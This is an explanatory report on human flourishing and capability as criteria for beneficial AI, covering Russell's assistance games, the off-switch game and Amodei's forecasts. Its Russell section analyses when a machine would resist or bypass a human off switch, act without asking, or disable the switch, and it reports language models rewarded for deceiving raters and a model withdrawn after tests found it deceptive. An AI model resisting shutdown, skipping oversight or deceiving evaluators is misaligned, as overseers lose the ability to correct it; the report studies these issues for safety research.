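# Human Flourishing and Expanded Capability as Criteria for Beneficial AI

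## What it means to judge AI by human flourishing and capability

Beneficial AI is artificial intelligence that leaves people better off. Much of the research in this area is about preventing harm, such as keeping AI systems from deceiving people, helping attackers or escaping human control. Some researchers propose two further criteria for judging AI. One is human flourishing, which means a life going well as a whole, in health, relationships, meaning, character and achievement as well as pleasure. The other is capability, the economist Amartya Sen's word for a real freedom to do or be something that a person has reason to value. Preventing harm does not guarantee that an AI system will promote either one. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) note in *Positive Alignment* that a system can become safer without getting better at promoting flourishing.

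Suppose a student has to write a history essay and can use either of two AI tutors. One writes the essay for her. The other asks what she thinks caused the war, points out that her second paragraph contradicts her fourth, and has her revise until the argument holds. Suppose the finished essays are identical and correct. When the teacher sets another essay the following week, the student can write it herself only if she used the second tutor.

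Two AI systems may do a task equally well but have different effects on the world. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) argues that success should be measured by what happens in the world when people deploy a system, not by the accuracy of its outputs. This measure does not specify which consequences count.

Preference satisfaction is the view that something benefits people to the extent that it gives them what they want. By this standard, the first tutor did better if the student wanted to hand something in and go to bed, and the second did better if she wanted to pass the exam in June. Very likely she wanted both. This matters in practice because developers train chat assistants partly on people's rankings of rival answers. Laukkonen and colleagues observe that such methods are not tied to any particular value system, so if the people doing the ranking like finished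 essays, the training will produce assistants more like the first tutor.

The two remaining standards are whether a person's life went better and whether she can now do more. These can differ. A student who learns to write well but never writes again has gained an ability she doesn't use, and it is not obvious that her life went better for it. A firmer judgment requires a theory of what a good life is, and then an account of what it means to be able to do something.

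### Theories of a good life

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is good for a person, rather than good in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but doesn't benefit the painting. A theory of well-being has to explain which things are good for people and why. Two philosophers can agree, for example, that reading novels makes a life better but disagree about the reason.

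Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, measured pleasures chiefly by how long they last and how intense they are. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace, without their ever finding out that none of it is happening. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, and if they are right, something besides experience matters. Hedonists can reply that people who aim straight at pleasure tend to get less of it, so a stubborn attachment to real achievement may be a habit that brings more pleasure. This reply is strong enough that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry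 criticises the custom of dismissing hedonism after briefly describing the thought experiment.

Preference satisfaction, which philosophers usually call desire theory, easily avoids the objection raised by the machine. The would-be novelist wanted to write a novel, and on the machine she only has the impression of writing one, so her desire goes unfulfilled. Economists had another reason to adopt the theory, since they can observe choices but not pleasure. But a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit counts against the theory. Someone offers you a drug that will give you a strong desire for more of it every morning. It brings no pleasure, going without it hurts, and the supply is free and endless. Taking it would fill your life with satisfied desires, but you have no reason to take it.

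Desire theorists have tried to fix their theory in several ways. They can give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, but then a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood, and doesn't know what life outside is like, does best by staying. They can count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants more than anything to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, and some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be best for her. Heathwood, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), distinguishes wanting something in the behavioural sense, which is being disposed to pursue it, from finding it genuinely appealing, and holds that only the second kind of wanting bears on well-being. That distinction is useful for judging software that people keep opening but do not much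 like.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit people for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. This fits the common conviction that a contented person whose friends are all only pretending to like them is missing something. The usual complaint is that the theory is elitist because, as *AI Wellbeing* puts it, an item on the list might count towards your well-being even if it left you "utterly cold and uninterested". Some philosophers therefore accept a hybrid theory, on which knowledge and friendship benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them.

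A bare list of goods doesn't explain what its items have in common. Perfectionism, which draws on Aristotle, has the advantage of offering an explanation, which is that the items are good for people because they develop human nature. Its weakness is that being a good example of a human being is different from being well off. Someone can accept that a good example of a human being would be virtuous and still doubt that virtue is best for the person who has it.

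Laukkonen and colleagues' notion of flourishing is closest to the objective lists. It includes physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and close relationships, and researchers have built large surveys on much the same headings. But it also includes life satisfaction, which depends on a person's own attitude, so the notion is partly subjective. It seems to favour the second tutor, at least if the student's evening was not ruined, but that doesn't mean anyone may force this tutor on the student. A theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, and a philosopher can hold a demanding view of the good life while also holding that no one may interfere in other people's lives for their own good.

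### Functionings and capabilities

Sen came to the subject from the study of poverty, and he complained that economists were measuring the wrong thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* retells his example of a bicycle. A bicycle gives most people a way to get around, but it doesn't do this for a person without legs, even if she finds it delightful. We therefore can't tell whether someone can get to work from the goods she owns or the pleasure they bring her.

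So Sen looks at what people do and are. A functioning is something a person actually achieves, such as being well nourished, being literate or taking part in politics. A capability is the freedom to achieve it. More exactly, take every combination of functionings that a person could bring about if she chose to: that set is her capability, and the life she leads is the one combination she picks from it. (Sen first used the word in the singular, for the whole set. He and others later spoke of capabilities in the plural, for particular freedoms such as literacy or health.)

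Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, uses hunger to distinguish functioning from capability. He imagines two equally undernourished people, one who is very poor and has no food, and another who is fasting for religious reasons. Their nutritional functioning is the same, but their capability differs because the person who is fasting could eat. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, makes the same point with Gandhi, who fasted in protest at British rule and whose body was in no better state than a famine victim's. A measure that records only outcomes would miss this difference in capability.

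Sen argues that more options do not always mean more capability. A tenth brand of washing powder adds an option but almost no value. Ridding a region of malaria adds no options, since nobody there can now choose to live with malaria, but it greatly enlarges what the inhabitants can do. In Sen's notation, if x is a better life than y, and y than z, then the set {x, z} is better than {y, z}, though each contains two lives. This matters for AI because products can very easily multiply choices.

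The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* also stresses how much people differ in their ability to convert goods into real opportunities. Illness, bad roads, local crime and social customs all affect this ability. By the same reasoning, equal access to an AI tutor would not give a confident reader and a struggling one equal capability. Even if both were satisfied, their capabilities could still differ, since people in hard circumstances often learn to want less, which economists and philosophers call adaptive preference.

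For the first tutor, we need a distinction that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2011) draws in *Creating Capabilities* and that Sen's examples leave implicit. Internal capabilities are a person's trained skills and traits. Combined capabilities are those skills and traits together with the social, political and economic conditions for using them. A state that teaches its citizens to argue and then jails them for arguing has given them the internal capability but not the combined one.

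The first tutor reverses this, giving the student every opportunity to submit an essay but no skill in writing one. As long as the tutor stays available, she can hand in essays whenever she likes, which is surely a freedom of some sort. Few people would think a cyclist worse off for being unable to cover the same distance on foot. Whether the tutor has widened her capability therefore depends on which functioning she has reason to value. It has if she values having an essay, but not if she values working out an argument of her own. The answer also depends on how secure her access is, because a freedom that ends with a subscription is limited. Nussbaum adds that people can lose a skill when they have no occasion to use it, and experiments on learning with AI now test how often that happens.

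### Nussbaum's list and Sen's refusal

Nussbaum wanted a theory of basic justice, and for that she needed to say which capabilities matter most. She names ten:

- life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes safety from violence
- use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotions and attachments
- practical reason, or forming a view of the good and planning one's life by it
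- affiliation with others, on terms of equal respect
- relations with other species and the natural world
- play
- control over one's political and material environment.

She argues that a decent government owes every citizen at least a threshold level of each of the ten, and that it can't make up for a shortfall in one with a surplus of another. This rule is demanding when applied to AI, because a system that improved medicine would still fail it if the system left people with no say in how they are governed.

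Nussbaum holds that each item on the list must be defended on its merits rather than derived from human nature, since a child loses nothing valuable if a natural capacity for cruelty withers. She also makes capabilities the goal rather than functionings, so a government should ensure that people can be healthy but leave them free to live unhealthily. Children are an exception, since compulsory schooling prepares them for adult freedom. This exception bears on the two tutors. On Nussbaum's view, there is a good case for an AI tutor that refuses to write a nine-year-old's essay, but a much weaker one for a system that refuses to draft an adult's letter.

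Sen accepts lists of capabilities but rejects a single list that theorists fix for every purpose and for all time. He helped design the United Nations' Human Development Index around a very short list, and he calls Nussbaum's use of hers extremely useful for setting out minimal rights. But different exercises need different lists. Public argument also changes what people see as important, as when feminist economists drew attention to freedom from fixed family roles. Priorities also change with conditions. In India in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on schooling and basic health and not worry about whether everyone could communicate across the country. Once the internet arrived, access to it became an important capability.

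That last example is awkward for anyone who hopes to write a permanent list of human goods into an AI system, since the technology itself may change what belongs on the list. But Nussbaum offers her list as a proposal, open to challenge, and she fairly points out that rival approaches also rest on value judgments, often unacknowledged ones. Even if a company publishes no list, its engineers will have made choices about what the system promotes.

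Some comparisons are possible without fixed weights. An arrangement that gives people more of something valuable and no less of anything else is better, whatever the weights. When there are both gains and losses, rough agreement on weights may be enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which four people value a unit of literacy at w units of health, where w is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5. One unit of literacy with two of health is worth w + 2, and two of literacy with one of health is worth 2w + 1. The first exceeds the second by 1 − w, which is positive for all four people, so they agree on the ranking despite disagreeing about the weights. Where rough agreement isn't enough to settle the ranking, Sen would rather leave two lives unranked than invent a number.

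### Understanding, capability and experience

People who hope for more from AI than safety tend to name three things it could enlarge: what people understand, what they are free to do, and the range of experience open to them. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes AI as able to enlarge "human freedom, abundance and collective intelligence", but also warns of productivity without prosperity. Freedom here is close to capability, and collective intelligence is close to understanding, while abundance is a means to other ends.

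Capability, understanding and variety of experience do not necessarily grow together. Villagers who are no longer at risk of malaria have gained capability, though they may have no idea how the disease was eliminated. If a machine designed the method and no scientist could follow it, nobody's understanding would have grown. A citizen who has learned to judge her government but is not allowed to speak has gained understanding without gaining freedom. A lifetime on Nozick's experience machine could offer more kinds of experience than any human being has ever had, while the person inside did nothing and held many false beliefs. Anyone who claims that AI will expand human life should therefore say which of the three they mean and what happens to the other two.

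The word "capability" has several meanings. Russell uses "AI capabilities" to mean what machines can do, which is now the usual sense among AI researchers. Nussbaum's "internal capabilities" are skills. From here on, this report uses "capability" only in Sen's sense, a person's real freedom to do or be something, and "ability" for a skill that a person has without a machine's help.

Russell also defines general-purpose AI as systems that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any kind of task that people can do well. The choice between the two tutors matters beyond schools because a general-purpose system could substitute for any of a person's abilities, whereas a pocket calculator substitutes for only a few. Laukkonen and colleagues estimate that more than a billion people already use standalone AI systems each month.

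## Stuart Russell's position: machines that serve preferences they are unsure of

Russell thinks general-purpose AI could give everyone on Earth a comfortable life. He also thinks the principle engineers use to design AI makes disaster likely once the machines are powerful enough, and he has spent more than a decade working on a replacement for it.

### What success would be worth

Russell considers the goal of giving everyone a living standard that would count as respectable in a developed country, which is more modest than science-fiction hopes such as living forever. He puts "respectable" at the 88th percentile in the United States, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary. Reaching it would not require revolutionary inventions. A large project now needs many specialists spread across layers of contractors and subcontractors, whereas every general-purpose AI system would have all of humanity's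 knowledge and skills. Politics and economics aside, each person could have at their disposal an organization of software agents and robots able to build a bridge, improve crop yields, cook dinner for a hundred guests or teach children to read.

Russell estimates that world output would have to rise from $76 trillion a year to $750 trillion, an increase of $674 trillion. The last tenfold rise in output per head took from 1820 to 2010. Economists value a permanent yearly income as the sum someone would have to invest today to receive it. At a return of 5% a year, the increase is worth $674 trillion divided by 0.05, or about $13.5 quadrillion. The value falls to $9.4 quadrillion if the technology takes ten years to phase in, and to $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty. In the talk *AI*, Russell (2024) put the minimum at around $15 quadrillion and remarked that a trillion dollars for data centres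 is not a lot of money by comparison.

The figure would be the same if a handful of companies owned all the robots, a danger Russell himself raises. It also includes some growth that would presumably have happened without AI. Robots can't multiply land or human attention, and Russell expects both to become relatively more expensive. Sen's complaint about economists applies too, because the figure measures income and not what people are able to do with it. In one respect the figure may be too low, since it includes nothing for new science or medicine.

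### The trouble with fixed objectives

Most AI research has followed what Russell calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective, such as minimising travel time or winning at chess, and the machine works out how to achieve it. This has worked well because the objectives were easy to state and the machines could do little else. Russell sees very little chance that anyone could state completely and correctly what people want in the wider world. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) summarises his reasoning that nobody can list every goal, exception and caveat and give each its proper weight, or even know what the right ones are. His usual illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food. A machine whose only objective was to prevent climate change might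 achieve it by getting rid of the people who cause it.

Greater power makes the problem worse, because a powerful machine has more ways of meeting the objective as written and more ways of preventing interference. A machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist interference, because almost any objective gives it a reason to stay on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

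Russell traces the mistake to how AI researchers define intelligence. People count as intelligent when they act in ways likely to achieve their objectives, and researchers applied the same definition to machines. But a machine pursues whatever objectives somebody gave it. If those differ from a person's own objectives, the machine becomes worse for her as it gets better at achieving them.

### Three principles and a game

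In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes three principles for designing machines:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The machine's ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean how a person would rank complete futures, including risky ones. The history student's wishes to go to bed and to pass the exam in June both count, as would a wish to be able to write without help. This is still a form of preference satisfaction, so such a machine gives weight to flourishing and capability only as far as people want them. Russell uses "behaviour" just as broadly, to cover choices, requests, commands, doing nothing, and the objects and institutions that people have made.

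The design works only because people keep providing evidence of their preferences while the machine runs. If the machine could never learn more about what someone wants, it might as well act on the average of its guesses. It would then have a fixed objective again, and its uncertainty would make no difference.

The mathematical version of this is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defined it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a hidden quantity θ (theta), which stands for what the person wants. She knows θ. The robot has only a prior, which is a probability for each value that θ might take, and she knows the prior too. In the usual version she acts first. The robot then revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the chance that she would have acted as she did if that θ were the true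 one:

new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × chance of her action given θ

Finally, the robot takes the action with the highest expected reward under the new probabilities, and the next round begins. Because the robot and the person share the reward, both gain when the robot's estimate of θ improves, so nobody has to program the robot to learn or instruct the person to teach.

Much depends on how the robot interprets the person's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding toy blocks to a small tower. The person wants one of two shapes, A or B. For A, the next block must go at the side. For B, it can go at the side or on top, and either is equally good. She wants A, so she puts a block at the side. Suppose the robot assumes that she is simply building the shape she wants. Then it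 calculates that she would certainly make this move if she wanted A, and would make it half the time if she wanted B. If the robot's prior for A was 30%, its new probability is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%, so it goes on to build B. Putting the block on top would have confirmed B. Whenever the prior for A is below one third, no move gets her the shape she wants.

This robot satisfies all three of Russell's principles, but she can't yet correct it. The remedy is for the robot to treat her moves as partly a message. Someone who wanted B could have shown it by building upwards, so a block at the side means A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one exchange of this kind is enough for the robot to identify the goal in games where each goal has an action that can single it out. Most assistance games don't meet this condition, and solving them exactly is computationally intractable.

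### The off switch

Russell says the core of the control problem is whether people can turn a machine off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this with a small game in which a robot can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells Russell's example of a software assistant, Rob, that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob doesn't know what the booking is worth to her. Every value from −40 to 60 is equally likely, and a negative value means that she would rather not go.

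Booking at once is worth 10 on average, the midpoint of the range. Switching off is worth 0. If Rob asks first, there is a 40% chance that the value is negative, in which case Alice refuses and gets 0. In the other 60% of cases she accepts, and the value averages 30. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking at once, because Alice has a 40% chance of preventing a booking that would lose 20 on average.

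Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version. If the person always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision. It does strictly better whenever it assigns some probability to the plan being good for her and some to it being bad.

The advantage of asking shrinks as the machine grows more certain. If the value lies between −10 and 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Neth supposes that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, perhaps because the line is bad or she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better to book without asking once ε passes about 1.2%. For the original range, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, and it stays worthwhile until Alice is wrong about 31% of the time.

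There is also a formula for the case in which the robot's uncertainty about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting is

σ² × r − |μ| × c

where r is how steeply the person's chance of approving rises with the plan's true value, on average, and c is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty therefore favours waiting, as does better human judgment. A strong expectation in either direction counts against it, in proportion to how often she would overrule it.

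A machine should not always defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Neth accepts that Rob's refusal to ask can be rational, but is not reassured by this. The off-switch result was attractive because designers would not have to write down the right objective, since the machine would defer to people anyway. If deference depends on the machine's prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Russell has imagined a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. In Neth's version, a machine that is confident in the plan and thinks people might give misleading answers goes ahead without asking.

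Making the machine extremely unsure is not a full solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants accepts oversight more readily but is less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. Their game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision. If it could learn this another way, it might have reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. The off-switch result therefore gives a machine a real reason to defer to people, but only while the machine is unsure and the people are fairly good judges.

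### Helping people without knowing what they want

Russell writes that even a machine that knows nothing about human preferences will take "empowering" actions, which expand the set of actions available to people. He states this without a proof.

A simple model shows why it is plausible. Suppose a person will choose one of several options, and the machine does not know how much she values any of them. Each option's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The best of n options is then worth n/(n + 1) on average, which is 1/2 for one option, 2/3 for two and 4/5 for four. If the machine picks for her, the expected value is only 1/2 however many options there are, so it does better to widen the choice and let her make it.

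The model needs several assumptions. The options have to differ in ways that she cares about, so a tenth brand of washing powder doesn't count. She has to choose well, and choosing has to take little effort. She must not care which options are available apart from the one she chooses, whereas someone who has given up drinking might prefer a house with no alcohol in it. Effects on other people matter too, because a machine that lets one person build a factory may leave the neighbours with fewer options. And a larger set of actions is not the same as a larger capability in Sen's sense, let alone a greater ability. The tutor that writes essays on demand gives the student a new action without necessarily improving the student's own writing.

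Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have a firmer result for their special class of games. Their robot is "maximally empowering", meaning that the person can convey and achieve any of the possible goals, whatever the robot's prior beliefs. Other researchers have written formulas for empowerment that a machine could maximise directly.

### From toy problems to Minecraft

Until recently, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The person has a blueprint of a house that the assistant can't see, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses.

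A standard training method failed because most blocks that the assistant placed early in training were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues did better by separating prediction from action. Their neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

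Sixteen people then built houses alone, with this assistant, with one trained to imitate a human expert, and with a human expert. On a five-point scale, they rated the assistance-game assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than when they built alone. When that assistant made the walls too tall and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the others.

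These are good results, but the players had a blueprint of exactly what they wanted, and nobody has a blueprint of their own preferences. The study also counted it as a success when people did less. That makes sense if the goal is to have a house, but someone who plays Minecraft because she likes building might disagree.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, gives the first provably efficient learning methods for assistance games that repeat over many rounds. In the long run, the person and the assistant together achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. No efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The guarantee covers preferences that change over time, but not preferences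 that change in response to what the assistant does.

### Language models and the unattainable goal

Companies make their chat assistants differently. They first train a language model to predict human text and then adjust it so that people rate its answers highly. Laidlaw and colleagues object that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, which rewards deception. They add that scoring one reply at a time discourages the model from asking what the user meant.

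Russell's deeper objection concerns imitation. People pursue goals, so a system that learns to imitate them is likely to acquire human goals and pursue them as its own. He mentions chatbots that have tried to persuade users to marry them, a normal goal for a person but a deviant one for a machine. It is hard to tell from such conversations whether the chatbot had a goal or was reproducing the sort of thing people write, so the example is weaker than the general argument. In 2022, Russell predicted that within a decade the field would move back towards modular systems built on logic and probability, but so far companies have kept building on language models. He conceded in 2024 that assistance games were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT.

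Assistance games can, however, be combined with existing language models without retraining them, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) do in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. When a request is ambiguous, their system, REVOIR, lists several guesses at what the user means and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much that answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering the question.

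On a set of household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model the researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions. REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as that model, and it also did better than a system that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, so more reasoning doesn't by itself produce the behaviour Russell wants. A language model simulated the users in these tests, and real people may answer less helpfully.

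Laidlaw and colleagues also want to train language models by having them play assistance games. The model would converse with a simulated user whose task it didn't know, and a second model would judge at the end whether the task was complete. This would remove much of the reward for merely appearing successful. But θ would then be a written description of a task, which specifies much less than a ranking of complete futures.

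In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (October 2026). According to a Ukrainian account of his remarks, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said people assume that the only solution is to build machines that are perfectly aligned with humans and know exactly what we want, a goal he called unattainable. He regrets the term "alignment", which he first used in 2014. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as something developers complete once before leaving the system to run on its own.

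This fits what he had argued all along, though it may sound like a retreat. An assistance game never requires the machine to know exactly what people want. In the hotel example, a machine that was certain would gain nothing by asking. Russell wants a machine that people can keep correcting because its knowledge of them stays incomplete.

He also called for compulsory state certification of AI models before release, as with passenger aircraft, and criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development instead. Certification needs a standard of proof, and Russell wants formal mathematical guarantees. Neth argues that proving a machine will defer takes strong assumptions about how machines reason and how well they can read people, which real machines may not satisfy. Very little can be proved from weaker assumptions that fit more machines. Russell's reply, in effect, is that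 engineers should build systems from components they understand, so that the assumptions hold by design.

### What still has to be solved

Russell acknowledges that much technical work remains. Researchers would have to rebuild search, planning and the other branches of AI without the assumption of a known objective. The machine's prior must not rule out what people actually want. It also needs a realistic model of human error, or it might watch someone lose at chess and conclude that she wanted to lose. It would have to weigh the preferences of many people against one another, including those of people who wish others harm, and cope with preferences that change. The original theory assumed that the human and the machine can both see everything relevant, and new kinds of failure appear when they can't. Russell expects that many machines playing assistance games at once would cooperate rather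 than interfere with one another, but nobody has proved this.

Russell thinks that even if researchers solve all of this, a good outcome depends on broad agreement to adopt safe designs, a way to stop people from deploying unsafe ones, the benefits reaching more than a few owners, and people continuing to exert themselves when machines could run civilization for them.

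## Faster discovery and material abundance as the promise of AI

Russell's estimate of what AI could be worth leaves out new science and medicine, which several heads of AI companies consider the main reason to build it. They expect AI to make discoveries much faster than people can, and those discoveries to bring longer lives, cheap energy and an end to most poverty. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the most detailed version in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The essay sketches the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, assuming that people have dealt with its risks.

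All these executives sell AI, and Amodei acknowledges the conflict of interest. He writes that AI companies "can come off like propagandists" when they talk about the technology's benefits, and that too much "talking your book" is bad for the soul. He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks people need hope as well as fear.

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought in 2024 that it could arrive as early as 2026.

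### The argument for faster biology

Amodei proposes asking about the marginal return to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is low in an air force that has run out of planes, because hiring more pilots would help little.

He thinks it helps a great deal in biology. He estimates that more than half of progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or alter them precisely. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists came across CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could be a general tool for editing genes. Successful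 projects also often start small, when few people think they are promising, so money doesn't seem to be the main constraint.

Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, a prospect he calls the "compressed 21st century". That pace would require AI that does a biologist's whole job, including inventing methods and directing experiments through robots or human assistants, rather than only analysing existing data.

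Amodei's evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. Scientists who succeed once attract money and good colleagues, which helps them succeed again, and almost any discovery looks overdue in hindsight. The long wait for CRISPR may show only that too few people were looking. That would still support his forecast, since millions of AI biologists could add greatly to the search.

### What would slow it down

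Amodei expects limits on what intelligence can achieve. Cells take time to grow, and animal experiments can take months. Good data is often missing. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and institutions restrict what people will do or allow, and the laws of physics can't be broken.

Waiting for experiments limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a project takes ten years, two of which researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish. Infinitely fast thinking would cut the project to two years, a fivefold speed-up. If unavoidable waiting takes up a share *s* of the time, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/*s*, so a tenfold speed-up requires a share of no more than a tenth. Running many projects in parallel produces more discoveries each year, but it doesn't shorten any one project, so it doesn't help when one discovery has to come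 before another. This is roughly why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one year.

Clinical trials are the obvious obstacle to faster discovery. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and detecting so small a benefit takes a very large trial. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well and won approval in nine months, and he thinks two months would arguably have been enough. If each drug took about a year, researchers would have time for several attempts within the decade.

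But stronger drugs can't always be tested faster. To learn whether a drug prevents dementia 20 years from now, researchers must either wait 20 years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the disease. Amodei recognises this difficulty for drugs against ageing and hopes that AI will provide better animal and cell models, or even simulations. He also admits that if AI did double the human lifespan, people might not know it by the end of the decade.

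The blog Programmable Mutter cites Ramani and Wang, who give reasons to doubt that AI can get around such bottlenecks, however intelligent it is. One could also argue that Amodei is too cautious, because AI that designs better AI would not stop at the level of gifted humans and might invent much faster ways of experimenting. Amodei expects AI to improve itself, but he thinks outside limits will reduce the effect. He also thinks a slower pace is better for society, which can absorb only so much change at once.

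### From disease to government

Amodei's list of medical gains includes preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases, reducing cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says he used no rigorous method to produce the list and that its details will almost certainly be wrong.

Amodei expects similar progress on mental illness, with most conditions cured or prevented. New drugs and more precise ways to measure and adjust neural activity would contribute. Research on AI may also help directly, because artificial networks are much easier to experiment on than brains. In one case, researchers discovered a mechanism in AI systems that neuroscientists later found in mice. He also hopes AI will relieve milder everyday problems and give people more "cognitive and mental freedom".

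Amodei is less confident about poverty, because economies depend on human institutions and corruption can defeat good plans. Output per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In a passage that AI for Less Suffering reproduces, he imagines better economic decisions adding 10 percentage points to the developing world's yearly growth and the spread of new technology adding another 10. The combined 20% is twice the rate that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. Leaving population growth aside, $2,000 growing at 20% a year becomes about $12,400 after ten years and takes about 20 years to reach $75,000. Even this scenario would therefore leave a large gap at the end of the decade he describes, and he accepts that poorer countries won't fully catch up at first.

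Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI, deny rivals the chips they need, and share the benefits with countries that support it. Within democracies, AI might help courts judge more consistently and help citizens claim the public services they are entitled to. He calls these ideas vague and possibly too utopian.

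In 2024, he expected that workers would stay useful for a while by doing whatever AI did badly or expensively, but that AI would eventually become so good and cheap that the present economy would no longer make sense. He suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution. He worries less about meaning, which he thinks comes mostly from relationships rather than paid work.

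### Where other company leaders differ

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has made bolder forecasts than Amodei. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, sceptically quotes his prediction that "an era of maximum human flourishing", in which people travel to the stars, will begin in 2030. Amodei avoids talk of space travel because he thinks it makes people take the subject less seriously. By July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was probably only a few years away. He defines AGI as AI that can do everything the brain can do. According to The Decoder, he thinks it could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster.

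Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that he expects ideas and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, while people continue to love their families and swim in lakes.

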